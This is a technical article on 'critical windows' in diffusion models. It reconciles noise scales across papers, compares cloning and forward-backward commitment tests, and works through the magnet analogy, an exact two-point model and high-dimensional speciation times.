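# The critical window in diffusion generation: when samples commit to a class or mode

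## How diffusion models generate, and what it means for a sample to commit

A diffusion model generates new images, sounds or other data resembling its training examples. During training, a neural network receives examples with random noise mixed in and learns to estimate the clean originals. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time until a clean sample remains. Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, work this way.

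A diffusion model generates a sample in a few steps to a thousand, and the design treats none of them as special. Since 2023, several studies have argued that a sample's main features, such as whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, become fixed during a short part of the run called the critical window. They compare this change to a phase transition, such as cooling iron becoming a magnet. Judging the claim requires a common noise scale, because the papers measure progress in incompatible units, and a definition of "fixed" that an experiment can check.

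### Noise levels and the two samplers

Take a clean image $x_0$ with pixel values between −1 and 1, and add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel:

$$x = x_0 + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The noise level is σ. At σ = 0.1 the image looks grainy, at σ = 1 the noise is about as strong as the original image, and at σ = 100 the original is no longer visible.

This recipe keeps the picture at full strength while the total variance grows without limit, so *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) named it variance-exploding. Variance-preserving models shrink the picture as they add noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1000 variance-preserving steps, with $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly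 1 to nearly 0. Dividing such a sample by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ gives the variance-exploding form, so σ can be defined for both as the standard deviation of the noise divided by the scale of the remaining signal. The same division converts every other time variable in common use to σ.

| Progress measured by | σ equals | At σ = 10 | At σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| share of signal variance kept, $\bar\alpha_t$ | $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
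| step number in the model of Ho and colleagues | as above, through $\bar\alpha_t$ | about 675 | about 259 |
| continuous time $t$, with the signal shrinking as $e^{-t}$ | $\sqrt{e^{2t}-1}$ | 2.31 | 0.35 |
| remaining signal factor θ | $\sqrt{1-\theta^2}/\theta$ | 0.0995 | 0.707 |
| signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) | $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}$ | 0.01 | 1 |

Even σ has to be interpreted with care, because it is relative to the scale of the data. Models such as Stable Diffusion, which work on a compressed code of the image, have their own data scale. Resolution also matters, because neighbouring pixels in a large image carry nearly the same information, so averaging over them recovers shapes that the same σ would wipe out in a thumbnail.

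Removing the noise requires the score, the gradient $\nabla_x \log p(x;\sigma)$ of the log-density of the noised data. It points towards places where noisy samples are more common. The network need not learn it as such, because the score follows from the best guess at the clean image. Write $D(x;\sigma)$ for the average of all clean images that could lie behind the noisy image $x$, each weighted by its probability. This is the denoiser output, or posterior mean, and

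$$\nabla_x \log p(x;\sigma) = \frac{D(x;\sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The score is an arrow from the current noisy image to the average of its possible originals.

Song and colleagues built their samplers on a theorem that Anderson proved in 1982: the reverse of a diffusion process is itself a diffusion process, and the score is all one needs to run it. With σ as the clock, running downwards, the stochastic sampler is

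$$dx = -2\sigma\,\nabla_x \log p(x;\sigma)\,d\sigma + \sqrt{2\sigma}\,d\bar{w},$$

where $d\bar w$ is fresh random noise at every instant. The deterministic sampler, which Song and colleagues call the probability-flow ODE, halves the pull of the score and drops the noise:

$$dx = -\sigma\,\nabla_x \log p(x;\sigma)\,d\sigma.$$

In a step that lowers σ by one per cent, the deterministic sampler moves $x$ one per cent of the way towards $D$. The stochastic sampler moves it two per cent of the way and then adds new noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14σ. With a perfect score, the two produce the same distribution of samples at every noise level. But with the deterministic sampler the finished image depends only on the starting noise, as *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) points out, while with the stochastic sampler it also depends on the noise added at each step.

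### From the average of everything to one image

For a finite data set of images $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the denoiser output is a weighted average $\sum_i w_i y_i$ with weights proportional to $\exp(-\|x-y_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. The weights depend on how σ compares with the distances between images. Suppose the noisy image $x$ came from $y_1$, and let $y_2$ be another image at distance δ from $y_1$. Then $\log(w_1/w_2)$ is Gaussian with mean $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\delta/\sigma$. At σ = 10δ it is typically within 0.1 of zero, so the two images get nearly equal weight. At σ = δ/10 it is around 50, so $y_2$ contributes almost nothing to the average.

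When σ is much larger than the spread of the data, every training image gets about equal weight, and the denoiser output is close to the mean of the whole data set. For a collection of portraits, that mean is a blurry average face. When σ is much smaller than the gaps between images, the output is close to a single training image. A trained network only approximates this weighted average, which is why it can generate a new image rather than a copy of a training image. The claim about critical windows concerns the values of σ in between, where the denoiser output moves away from the mean.

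The sampler moves $x$ towards $D$, and $D$ depends on $x$, which creates a feedback loop. If chance pushes the noisy image slightly towards cats, the average of its possible originals becomes slightly more cat-like, and the next step pulls the image further the same way. At lower noise the push grows, but at high noise the feedback is too weak to matter. Ambrogioni (2023) shows in *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* that for very large σ the pull has a single resting point, the data mean, so a chance push towards cats fades.

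By one simple measure, the departure from the mean is gradual. Ho and colleagues measured the error in the network's prediction of the clean image on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the root-mean-square error fell steadily as the noise decreased, from 68 at σ ≈ 61 to 54 at σ ≈ 12, 38 at σ ≈ 3.4 and 12 at σ ≈ 0.34. If a sudden change occurs, it does not show up in pixel error averaged over all images, so one has to look at a more specific property, such as the class.

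### Commitment, and two ways to test for it

To test whether a partly denoised sample at noise level σ has committed to a class, we can finish generating from it many times, with fresh noise each time. The sample has committed if almost all the results belong to one class, and it has not if they divide among the classes in roughly the same proportions as the training data. Because commitment depends on what the sampler will produce, a committed sample can still look like static. The critical window is the range of noise levels over which samples go from uncommitted to committed.

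The cloning test does this with two copies. Ho and colleagues ran an early version on a model of celebrity faces, splitting the run at different steps and comparing the finished portraits. The portraits differed greatly when the run was split at the start (σ ≈ 157), but had the same gender, hair colour, eyewear, pose and expression when it was split later. The researchers count step 750 (σ ≈ 17) among the points where the noisy image already contains these attributes, though they aren't visible in it.

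*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the comparison as φ, the probability that two copies of a saved sample, finished with independent noise, end in the same class. For two equally common classes, φ is ½ at high noise and rises to 1 as the noise vanishes. If a saved sample has probability $p$ of ending as a cat, its copies agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and φ is the average of this over saved samples.

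Because φ rises continuously, the time at which a sample commits depends on the chosen cut-off. Biroli and colleagues put theirs near φ = 0.775, where their curves for data of different dimension cross, and call the corresponding time the speciation time. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.55 for a two-class experiment. If every saved sample leaned equally strongly towards one class, an agreement of 0.775 would mean a lean of 87 to 13, and 0.55 a lean of only 66 to 34. Neither cut-off requires a sample to end up in the same class almost always, and two papers can report quite different commitment times for the same curve.

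The forward-backward test adds noise to a finished image up to a chosen σ, runs the sampler back down, and compares the result with the original. In *SDEdit*, Meng, He and colleagues (2021) used this procedure to turn a user's rough coloured strokes into a realistic picture. More noise made the result more realistic but less faithful to the strokes. For reasonable paintings, they recommend starting between 0.3 and 0.6 of the way into the noising process, which would be σ between about 1.2 and 6 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, applied the procedure to clean images. Above σ = 10, the reconstruction kept only coarse attributes such as the overall colour scheme. Between 10 and 1 it kept the recognisable content, and below 1 it was nearly identical to the original.

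These ranges do not quite match the portrait results, where content already survived at σ ≈ 17. But both groups judged by looking at pictures, and neither counted how often a given feature survived.

Averaged over the whole distribution, and with a perfect stochastic sampler, the forward-backward test and reruns from a saved sample must give the same answer. Given the noisy image, the original and the reconstruction are two independent draws from the same distribution of possible originals, as two reruns are. Li and Chen (2024), who build their theory in *Critical windows* on the forward-backward test, expect it to put the thresholds at lower noise than reruns do, because the added noise can itself alter a feature. That may well happen for a particular image, and because trained networks are imperfect, the averaged results can also differ in practice. With a deterministic sampler, two reruns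 follow the same path and always agree, so only the forward-backward test is still informative, and "commitment" needs a different definition.

### Magnets, phase transitions and crossovers

Each atom in a piece of iron behaves like a tiny magnet, and neighbouring atoms have lower energy when they point the same way. In hot iron, thermal motion scrambles their directions, so their magnetism cancels out. Below a critical temperature, called the Curie temperature, the atoms line up and the whole piece becomes a magnet. Physicists track this kind of change with an order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and non-zero on the other. Here it is the magnetisation. The laws governing the atoms are the same in every direction, yet the cold magnet points in just one, which is called spontaneous symmetry breaking. The symmetry is still visible across a large collection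 of magnets, which point in different directions with none favoured overall.

Each run of a diffusion model ends in one class, while thousands of runs together reproduce the mixture in the training data. In the analogy with a magnet, the noise level corresponds to temperature and the data mean to the unmagnetised state. Ambrogioni works out the analogy term by term, treating the noisy image as an external magnetic field and the denoiser output as the magnetisation. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the cloning probability as the order parameter, which makes sense once one subtracts its high-noise value.

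Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system can have a phase transition. In a magnet of a few hundred atoms, thermal motion occasionally reverses the magnetization, and every average changes smoothly with temperature. The curves steepen as atoms are added, but they develop a true kink only in the limit of infinitely many. A change that stays gradual however large the system grows is called a crossover. Since no experiment can measure an infinite system, physicists repeat the measurement at several sizes and check whether the curve keeps getting sharper.

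The meaning of size is less obvious in a diffusion model. Biroli and colleagues take it to be the dimension of the data (the number of pixels, say) together with the number of training examples, and their two transitions are crossovers that become sharp thresholds only as both grow without limit. Ambrogioni instead imagines infinitely many coupled copies of the data point, so that the term "phase transition" can apply even to one-dimensional data. Ambrogioni's claim is about the points where the sampler's pull is zero, which can split at an exact noise level in any dimension, whereas Biroli and colleagues describe where random runs end up, which changes smoothly at finite size.

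An iron bar in an external field already has a preferred direction, so its magnetisation grows smoothly as it cools and no transition occurs, however large the bar. Diffusion can be biased in a similar way, because cats and dogs are not symmetric classes and a text prompt favours some outcomes from the start. Whether any symmetry remains to break in such cases has to be measured.

### The claim and its origin

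The early observations came from work with other aims. Ho and colleagues split their runs to find out how much the sampler's noise contributes, Meng and colleagues wanted an editing tool, and Choi and colleagues were looking for a better way to weight the training loss. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) gave the first symmetry-breaking account in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, starting from a calculation with two data points. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) examined reruns from saved noisy images as part of a study of which training images influence a generated one. In 2024, Biroli and colleagues published a theory for high-dimensional data, and Li and Chen gave the phenomenon its present name, citing all of these papers as evidence for it. The name has since spread beyond images. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language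 models* (2026) defines a window for discrete data by its two edges. Above the window, the score is nearly that of pure noise, and below it, one can decode the original from the noisy version with high accuracy.

The claim that grew out of this work has three parts, and each could be true without the next. The first is that there is an interval of noise levels outside which interventions make little difference to a sample's main features. Raya and Ambrogioni explain why one would expect this. The pull towards the mean cancels random fluctuations far above the critical noise level, and the pull towards the nearest data point cancels them far below it, so only fluctuations near the critical level grow. An early hint came from *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), where skipping up to the first 20% of the denoising run (everything above σ ≈ 25 on the linear schedule) hardly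 worsened FID (Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones). *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a more direct test. An image model produced a recognisable golden retriever when it received its class label only within an interval around the predicted window, and did much worse when it received the label everywhere except there.

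That interval, however, covered half of the model's time scale, whereas critical windows are supposed to be narrow. Li and Chen describe them as "narrow time intervals". How narrow a window looks depends on how time is measured. Choi and colleagues saw content appear between σ = 10 and σ = 1, which is a factor of ten in noise, about two units of continuous time, and 416 of the 1000 steps of Ho and colleagues. A schedule that spent fewer steps there would make the same window look sudden. A window's width therefore means little without the ratio of noise levels it spans, or a comparison with the length of the rest of the run.

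The last part of the claim is that the change inside the window is a symmetry-breaking phase transition. This requires an initial symmetry, a resting point at the mean that loses its stability, and a change that keeps sharpening as the system grows. A steep curve is not enough, since a model could pass from uncommitted to committed within a short interval without meeting any of these conditions if two unlike classes become distinguishable at about that noise level.

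## Two data points on a line: an exact calculation

The simplest data set that allows two outcomes contains two numbers. Raya and Ambrogioni placed one at +1 and the other at −1, each with probability ½. Generating a sample then means choosing a sign. The score of this data set has an exact formula, so we can work out on paper, without a neural network, whether there is a critical window, how wide it is, and whether the change inside it is a phase transition.

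### The potential and its resting points

Raya and Ambrogioni use variance-preserving noise. Write $a$ for the signal factor, which grows from nearly 0 to 1 during generation (the conversion table above lists it as θ). A noisy sample is then

$$x = a\,y + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,z, \qquad y = \pm 1,$$

and its noise level is $\sigma = \sqrt{1-a^2}/a$. Since the two data points have variance 1, the variance of $x$ is $a^2 + (1-a^2) = 1$ from start to finish. The density of $x$ consists of two Gaussian bumps centred at $+a$ and $-a$, and the score is

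$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = \frac{a\,D(x) - x}{1-a^2}, \qquad D(x) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{a x}{1-a^2}\right).$$

The denoiser output $D$ is a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that passes through zero and levels off at −1 and +1. $D$ is near 0 when $x$ could have come from either point, and near ±1 when only one of them is plausible.

Besides adding noise, the stochastic sampler pushes $x$ at a rate $\beta\,(\tfrac12 x + \nabla_x \log p)$, where β is the speed of the noise schedule. This push is called the drift. Raya and Ambrogioni treat it as the downhill slope of a landscape, or potential, which simplifies to

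$$u(x) = \beta\left[\frac{1+a^2}{4(1-a^2)}\,x^2 - \log\cosh\!\left(\frac{a x}{1-a^2}\right)\right].$$

The first term is a bowl with its lowest point at zero, and the second is a ridge that falls away from zero on both sides. At high noise $a$ is close to 0, the ridge is nearly flat, and samples roll back towards the middle. The resting points are the places where the slope vanishes:

$$(1+a^2)\,x = 2a\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{a x}{1-a^2}\right).$$

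Zero is always a solution. The left side is a straight line and the right side is an S-curve, so any other solutions are where the two cross away from zero. Near zero the line has slope $1+a^2$ and the curve has slope $2a^2/(1-a^2)$. While the line is steeper, they cross only at zero. When the curve is steeper, it moves away from the line near zero, then flattens and crosses it again, once on each side. The slopes are equal when $a^4 + 2a^2 - 1 = 0$, so the two new solutions appear at $a^2 = \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414$, or $a \approx 0.644$ and σ ≈ 1.19.

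Below that noise level, the origin repels and the two new resting points attract. They lie at about ±0.73 when σ = 1 and approach ±1 as the noise vanishes. This is a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one resting point splits into two symmetric ones. It requires the data points to be exactly balanced. Any asymmetry turns it into a fold, where a new resting point appears away from the old one.

### The same equation in a magnet

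Raya and Ambrogioni call their equation "strikingly similar" to the one for magnetisation in the Curie–Weiss model, a standard simplification of a magnet. Each atom in that model points up or down and feels the average direction $m$ of all the others, which gives

$$m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{J m + h}{T}\right),$$

where $J$ is the strength of the coupling, $h$ an external field and $T$ the temperature. The likeness is in fact exact. Substituting $x = 2am/(1+a^2)$ into the equation for the resting points turns it into $m = \tanh(m/T)$ with $T = (1-a^4)/2a^2$, which is the magnet's equation with $J = 1$ and no external field.

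In a magnet, a small magnetisation $m$ acts on every atom as a field, and the atoms respond with a new magnetisation of about $m/T$. If $T$ is above 1, the magnetisation shrinks with each round and dies out. It grows if $T$ is below 1, until the levelling-off of the S-curve stops the growth. The noisy sample and the denoiser output form the same feedback loop.

Ambrogioni analyzed the same two points with variance-exploding noise and found a simpler equation, $m = \tanh(m/\sigma^2)$, in which σ² acts as the temperature. The split comes at σ = 1 rather than 1.19, so the same data give two candidate values for the critical noise level.

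### Three thresholds for the same data

Causin and Marta (2026), in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models*, resolve this by separating a change in the number of peaks of the noised density from a change in the direction of the sampler's drift near a resting point. For two data points, finding either change requires only the slope of a function at the origin.

The curvature of the log-density at the origin has the same sign as $a^2/(1-a^2) - 1$. It is negative at high noise, where the two bumps merge into one peak, and it changes sign at $a^2 = \tfrac12$ ($a \approx 0.707$, σ = 1). At lower noise, the density has a dip at the origin and a peak on each side.

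For the stochastic sampler, the drift near the origin is $x$ times

$$\beta\left[\frac12 + \frac{2a^2-1}{(1-a^2)^2}\right],$$

which changes from attraction to repulsion at $a^2 = \sqrt2-1$, the value found above. Between σ ≈ 1.19 and σ = 1, the drift therefore pushes samples away from the most probable place on the line. The peak wears down throughout this interval, but only at σ = 1 does it become a dip.

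The deterministic sampler has the drift $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(x + \nabla_x \log p)$. Near the origin this is $x$ times

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left[1 + \frac{2a^2-1}{(1-a^2)^2}\right] = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\frac{a^4}{(1-a^2)^2} = \frac{\beta}{2\sigma^4},$$

which is positive for every σ. The origin repels from the first step, although very weakly at first: at σ = 10 the push is 10,000 times weaker than at σ = 1 for the same β. Since paths on a line cannot cross, the sign of the starting noise already decides the result.

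Causin and Marta show that the drift thresholds also depend on the noise schedule. Their formulas include the ratio of the initial pure noise's variance to the data's variance. This ratio is 1 in the variance-preserving case, and they plot an example where it is 2.

| Form of the process | Density at the origin becomes a dip | Stochastic drift starts to repel | Deterministic drift starts to repel |
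|---|---|---|---|
| variance-preserving, ratio 1 | σ = 1 | σ ≈ 1.19 | repels at every σ |
| shrinking signal, ratio 2 | σ = 1 | σ ≈ 1.11 | σ ≈ 1.41 |
| variance-exploding | σ = 1 | σ = 1 | σ = 1 |

The differences come from the choice of coordinates. A variance-preserving model multiplies the sample by $a$, which grows during generation, so part of the outward motion is only a change of scale. Dividing by $a$ removes that part, and all three thresholds then fall at σ = 1. Causin and Marta prove that, for any data set, this rescaling leaves the number of peaks in the density unchanged. The threshold σ = 1 is therefore a property of the data, while 0.644 is specific to one sampler and schedule.

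### How gradually the sign becomes fixed

None of these thresholds measures commitment. For that, suppose we stop the stochastic sampler at some noise level and guess the final sign from the current $x$. The best guess is the sign of $x$. For a sample that will end at +1, the current $x$ is Gaussian with mean $a$ and variance $1-a^2$, so the guess is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt\lambda}{2}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac1\sigma\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{4a^2}{1-a^2},$$

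where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The quantity λ is the squared distance between the two bumps, in units of the noise variance.

The same formulas give the cloning probability φ. A saved sample with denoiser output $D$ ends at +1 with probability $(1+D)/2$, so two of its clones agree with probability $(1+D^2)/2$. Averaging this probability over saved samples gives the last column.

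| $a^2$ | σ | λ | Best guess of the sign is right | Two clones agree (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 1.53 | 1.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 9.33 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 36.0 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Both probabilities rise smoothly, with no kink at σ = 1.19 or σ = 1. The best guess is already right 80% of the time at σ = 1.19, where the stochastic drift begins to repel. Its accuracy climbs from 60% at σ ≈ 3.9 to 99% at σ ≈ 0.43. This ninefold fall in noise takes about 400 of the 1000 steps in the schedule of Ho and colleagues. Moving the data points further apart, to $+c$ and $-c$, changes the formula to $\Phi(c/\sigma)$. This shifts the whole curve to higher noise but leaves its width, as a ratio of noise levels, unchanged.

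On this curve, φ reaches the two cut-offs described earlier, 0.55 and 0.775, at σ = 3 and σ = 1, a threefold difference in noise level.

### Why fluctuations near the threshold count most

Raya and Ambrogioni argue that the choice of a data point "almost exclusively depends on the noise fluctuations around the critical time". They use this to explain why a sampler should take its steps in a narrow interval around that time, and it led them to start sampling late in image models, near the expected threshold. In the two-point model, we can check how much each part of the run contributes to the choice.

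In variance-exploding coordinates the denoiser output is $D = \tanh(x/\sigma^2)$, whose slope is $(1-D^2)/\sigma^2$. The noise of about 0.14σ that the stochastic sampler adds as σ falls by one per cent therefore changes $D$ by a random amount with a standard deviation of about

$$0.14\,\frac{1-D^2}{\sigma}.$$

The drift in $D$ cancels out on average because $D$ is the expected final value, which has no predictable trend. At σ = 10 the random change in $D$ is at most 0.014, so early noise hardly affects the odds. At σ = 1 it can reach 0.14. At σ = 0.3, a sample at $x = 1$ has $1-D^2$ below one billionth, and the noise the sampler adds is unlikely to reverse its sign. The effect of the noise on $D$ grows as 1/σ while σ falls, then drops to almost nothing once $D$ is near 1 or −1.

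This supports Raya and Ambrogioni's claim about where the fluctuations matter, but not that they matter "almost exclusively" there. The final sign has a variance of 1, and the current sample accounts for a share of it equal to the average of $D^2$, or $2\varphi - 1$. That share is 31% at σ = 1.53 and 81% at σ = 0.65, so half of the variance comes from noise in this interval. Another 31% comes from earlier noise and 19% from later noise. When the stochastic drift turns repelling, at σ ≈ 1.19, the current sample already accounts for 44% of the variance.

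The bifurcation makes so little difference because it reverses the drift only near the origin, and most samples are elsewhere. In variance-preserving coordinates, $x$ has a standard deviation of 1 throughout. At σ ≈ 1.19, just after the change, only about 7% of samples lie within 0.1 of zero. The rest have been leaning to one side for some time.

*The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (Stančević and Ambrogioni, 2026) describes what happens to samples that do lie near the origin. Just past the threshold, small displacements grow exponentially, but the growth rate starts at zero. The displacements come from fresh noise in the stochastic sampler and from small differences in the starting point in the deterministic one. Linearising the stochastic sampler in variance-exploding coordinates shows that, starting from σ = 1, displacements grow by a factor of only 1.4 by σ = 0.7, and of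 5 by σ = 0.5. The paper also warns that analysing resting points is a purely local method, and that in high dimensions samples almost never come close to one.

### Critical exponents and diverging susceptibility

Ambrogioni's thermodynamic account goes further than the shared equation. It assigns the noisy sample a free energy, the quantity that a physical system at fixed temperature tends to minimise. For two points, and with an extra term that keeps $x$ from running away, it is

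$$\tilde F(x) = \frac{x^2}{2} - \sigma^2 \log\cosh\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The downhill slope of the free energy is $D - x$, the direction in which the sampler moves. The free energy has one minimum, at zero, when σ > 1 and two minima when σ < 1.

Physicists describe such a split by critical exponents, the powers with which quantities grow or shrink near the threshold. Ambrogioni finds that the new minima move away from zero in proportion to the square root of the distance from the threshold. Expanding the tanh gives $m \approx \pm\sqrt{3(1-\sigma^2)}$, which Causin and Marta also obtain for the peaks of the density. *Curie-Weiss magnet* (2013) derives the same law, $\sqrt{3|t|}$, for a magnet just below its critical temperature, where $t$ is the relative distance from that temperature. Exactly at σ = 1, a small external field $h$ produces a magnetisation given by $h \approx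 m^3/3$, so even a weak field has a large effect, and halving $h$ reduces $m$ by only about a fifth.

Susceptibility is the change in magnetisation per unit of external field. *Two-particle correlations and the metal-insulator transition* (2021) derives it for the Curie–Weiss model as a feedback formula. The direct response of the atoms is divided by one minus the gain of the loop, where the gain is the factor by which each round multiplies a small magnetisation. When the gain reaches 1, the denominator vanishes and the response becomes infinite. Applied to the two data points above the threshold, the formula gives

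$$\chi = \frac{1/\sigma^2}{1 - 1/\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 - 1},$$

which is 0.33 at σ = 2, 4.8 at σ = 1.1 and 50 at σ = 1.01. Its exponent, 1, is also that of the magnet. From the divergence Ambrogioni infers that the system becomes extremely reactive to noise, and conjectures that the diversity of generated samples depends on sampling this region properly.

This susceptibility measures how far the resting point moves if one holds σ fixed, switches off the noise and lets $x$ settle. Close to σ = 1, the restoring push is so weak that settling takes arbitrarily long. A sampler passes through this region in a finite number of steps, so $x$ does not have time to settle. The immediate response of the denoiser output to a change in $x$ is at most $1/\sigma^2$, which is 1 at the threshold. Ambrogioni also writes the susceptibility, up to a sign, as the variance of the possible clean samples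 divided by σ². In this model, that expression equals the immediate response and stays finite. The infinite value arises only when the feedback loop is repeated without limit.

Ambrogioni's infinite system of coupled copies is equally far removed from the sampler. It is the limit of a system of $K$ copies, each +1 or −1, in which every pair attracts. As $K$ grows without limit, the copies' average $m$ satisfies $m = \tanh(m/\sigma^2)$ exactly. For finite $K$, a field shared by all the copies can represent the attraction, and its probability density is proportional to $p(x;\sigma)^K$, where $p(x;\sigma)$ is the diffusion model's noised density.

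At σ = 0.9, the noised density has peaks near ±0.70 that are only 3% higher than the dip between them. Raising the density to the power $K = 100$ makes the peaks about 25 times as high as the dip, and $K = 1000$ makes them about $10^{14}$ times as high. A magnet of size $K = 1000$ would almost never reverse. The diffusion model corresponds to $K = 1$, so a sample at σ = 0.9 still crosses easily from one side to the other.

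The two-point model thus has an exact bifurcation but no narrow window, and the phase transition occurs in a magnet that the sampler never simulates. Commitment could become sharp only if something in the data grew as $K$ does, and the natural candidate is the number of dimensions.

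## Two clusters in high dimension: where the window lies and how narrow it is

Suppose photographs of one class are on average slightly brighter than photographs of another. Strong noise hides the difference in any single pixel, but averaging over a thousand pixels shrinks the noise about 32-fold, which may make the difference visible again. A larger image therefore carries more evidence about its class at the same noise level.

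Biroli and colleagues model this with two equally weighted Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, centred at $+m$ and $-m$, each with standard deviation $s$ in every direction. The length of $m$ is $\mu\sqrt d$, so the centres move apart as $d$ grows, but they still differ by about $2\mu$ in a typical coordinate. The simulations use $m = (1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and $s = 1$. With these values, even without added noise, the sign of a single coordinate identifies the correct cluster only 84% of the time.

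### From d dimensions to one

In variance-exploding coordinates, a noisy sample is $x = x_0 + \sigma z$. Only its component along $m$ helps to identify the cluster, because the two clusters look the same in every other direction. That component is Gaussian with mean $\pm\mu\sqrt d$ and variance $s^2 + \sigma^2$. This is the two-point model again, with the points moved out to $\pm\mu\sqrt d$ and a little extra noise from the spread of each cluster. The best guess of the final cluster is the sign of the component, and it is right with probability

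$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt d}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\right) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt d}{\sigma}\right)$$

when σ is much larger than $s$. Take $d = 10{,}000$ and μ = 1. At σ = 100, each coordinate has a signal of 1 under noise of 100, yet the guess from all of them together is right 84% of the time.

The clusters therefore become distinguishable around σ = μ√d. Biroli and colleagues measure progress by the continuous time $t$, in which the signal shrinks as $e^{-t}$ and σ is close to $e^t$ at high noise. In that unit the level is $\tfrac12\log d + \log\mu$. For large $d$ the constant $\log\mu$ hardly matters, so they define the speciation time as

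$$t_S = \tfrac12 \log d.$$

Generation runs from large $t$ down to zero, so a larger $t_S$ means that samples commit to a cluster earlier. Quadrupling the number of dimensions doubles the noise level at which they commit and adds 0.69 to $t_S$.

The probability φ that two clones end in the same cluster follows from the same one-dimensional picture. Write $G_+(y)$ and $G_-(y)$ for the densities of the component $y$ in the two clusters after noising. In variance-preserving coordinates they are Gaussians with means $\pm\mu\sqrt d\,e^{-t}$ and variance $1 - e^{-2t} + s^2 e^{-2t}$. A saved sample at $y$ ends in the positive cluster with probability $p = G_+/(G_+ + G_-)$. Averaging the agreement probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ over $y$ gives

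$$\varphi(t) = \frac12 \int \frac{G_+(y)^2 + G_-(y)^2}{G_+(y) + G_-(y)}\,dy.$$

At high noise the variance is close to 1, and the curve depends on $d$ only through $\mu\sqrt d\,e^{-t}$, which equals $\mu e^{-(t - t_S)}$. Adding dimensions therefore shifts the curve without changing its shape. With $\mu = s = 1$ the variance is exactly 1 at all times, so every curve passes through $\varphi = 0.775$ at $t = t_S$, the same value that the two-point model reaches at $\sigma = 1$. This explains the choice of cut-off. Biroli and colleagues simulated 10,000 cloned runs for each point on the curve, and the results matched the formula even at moderately large $d$.

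### One well becomes two

The sampler's motion also reduces to one dimension. Let $q = m \cdot x/\sqrt d$, with $x$ in variance-preserving coordinates. While noise dominates, the stochastic sampler moves $x$ with the drift $-x + 2me^{-t}\tanh(e^{-t}\,m\cdot x)$. Projecting the drift onto $m$ leaves an equation for $q$ alone, in which $q$ slides down the potential

$$V(q,t) = \tfrac12 q^2 - 2\mu^2 \log\cosh\!\left(q\sqrt d\,e^{-t}\right)$$

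while fresh noise pushes it about. Early in generation $\sqrt d\,e^{-t}$ is tiny, the second term is nearly flat, and the potential is a single well around zero. Later the second term wins near the centre, and two wells form.

The change happens when the curvature at zero, $1 - 2d\mu^2 e^{-2t}$, vanishes. Biroli and colleagues compute this time as $\tfrac12\log(2d\mu^2)$, or σ ≈ 141 for $d = 10{,}000$ and μ = 1. With the same $d$ and μ, the noised density develops its dip at σ ≈ 100. The two values differ for the same reason that 1.19 and 1 differ for two points on a line. Biroli and colleagues treat the choice between such values as a convention, since a factor of √2 in noise shifts $t_S$ by only 0.35 at any $d$.

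Samples do not commit as soon as there are two wells, because $q$ can still cross the barrier between them. For μ = 1 the noise acts on $q$ like a temperature of 1, and the chance of crossing falls roughly as $e^{-\text{height}}$. At σ = √d the barrier is only 0.65 high, so $q$ crosses easily. The height rises to 6.6 at σ = √d/2 and 16.6 at σ = √d/3, and by then crossings have practically stopped.

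Once $q$ is far from zero, the tanh in the drift is close to +1 or −1, and the drift becomes that of a single-cluster model. From then on the sampler fills in the details of its cluster without influence from the other. At very high noise the tanh is close to zero, and the score is that of pure noise. The score depends on the competition between the clusters only at intermediate noise levels.

*Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "speciation time" that are easy to confuse in this model. One is the time when a trajectory's class is settled, and the other is the time when the density changes shape. The shape can change at two separate times, because new resting points may appear far from the central well before that well becomes unstable. With two equal clusters, the new resting points split off from the centre just as it becomes unstable,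 so the two times coincide.

### A rule based on the largest eigenvalue

Real data do not come with a known vector $m$, but one can compute their covariance matrix. For the two clusters, its largest eigenvalue is $\Lambda = s^2 + d\mu^2$, with an eigenvector along $m$, so Λ can stand in for the squared distance $d\mu^2$. Biroli and colleagues propose the general rule

$$\Lambda e^{-2t_S} = 1.$$

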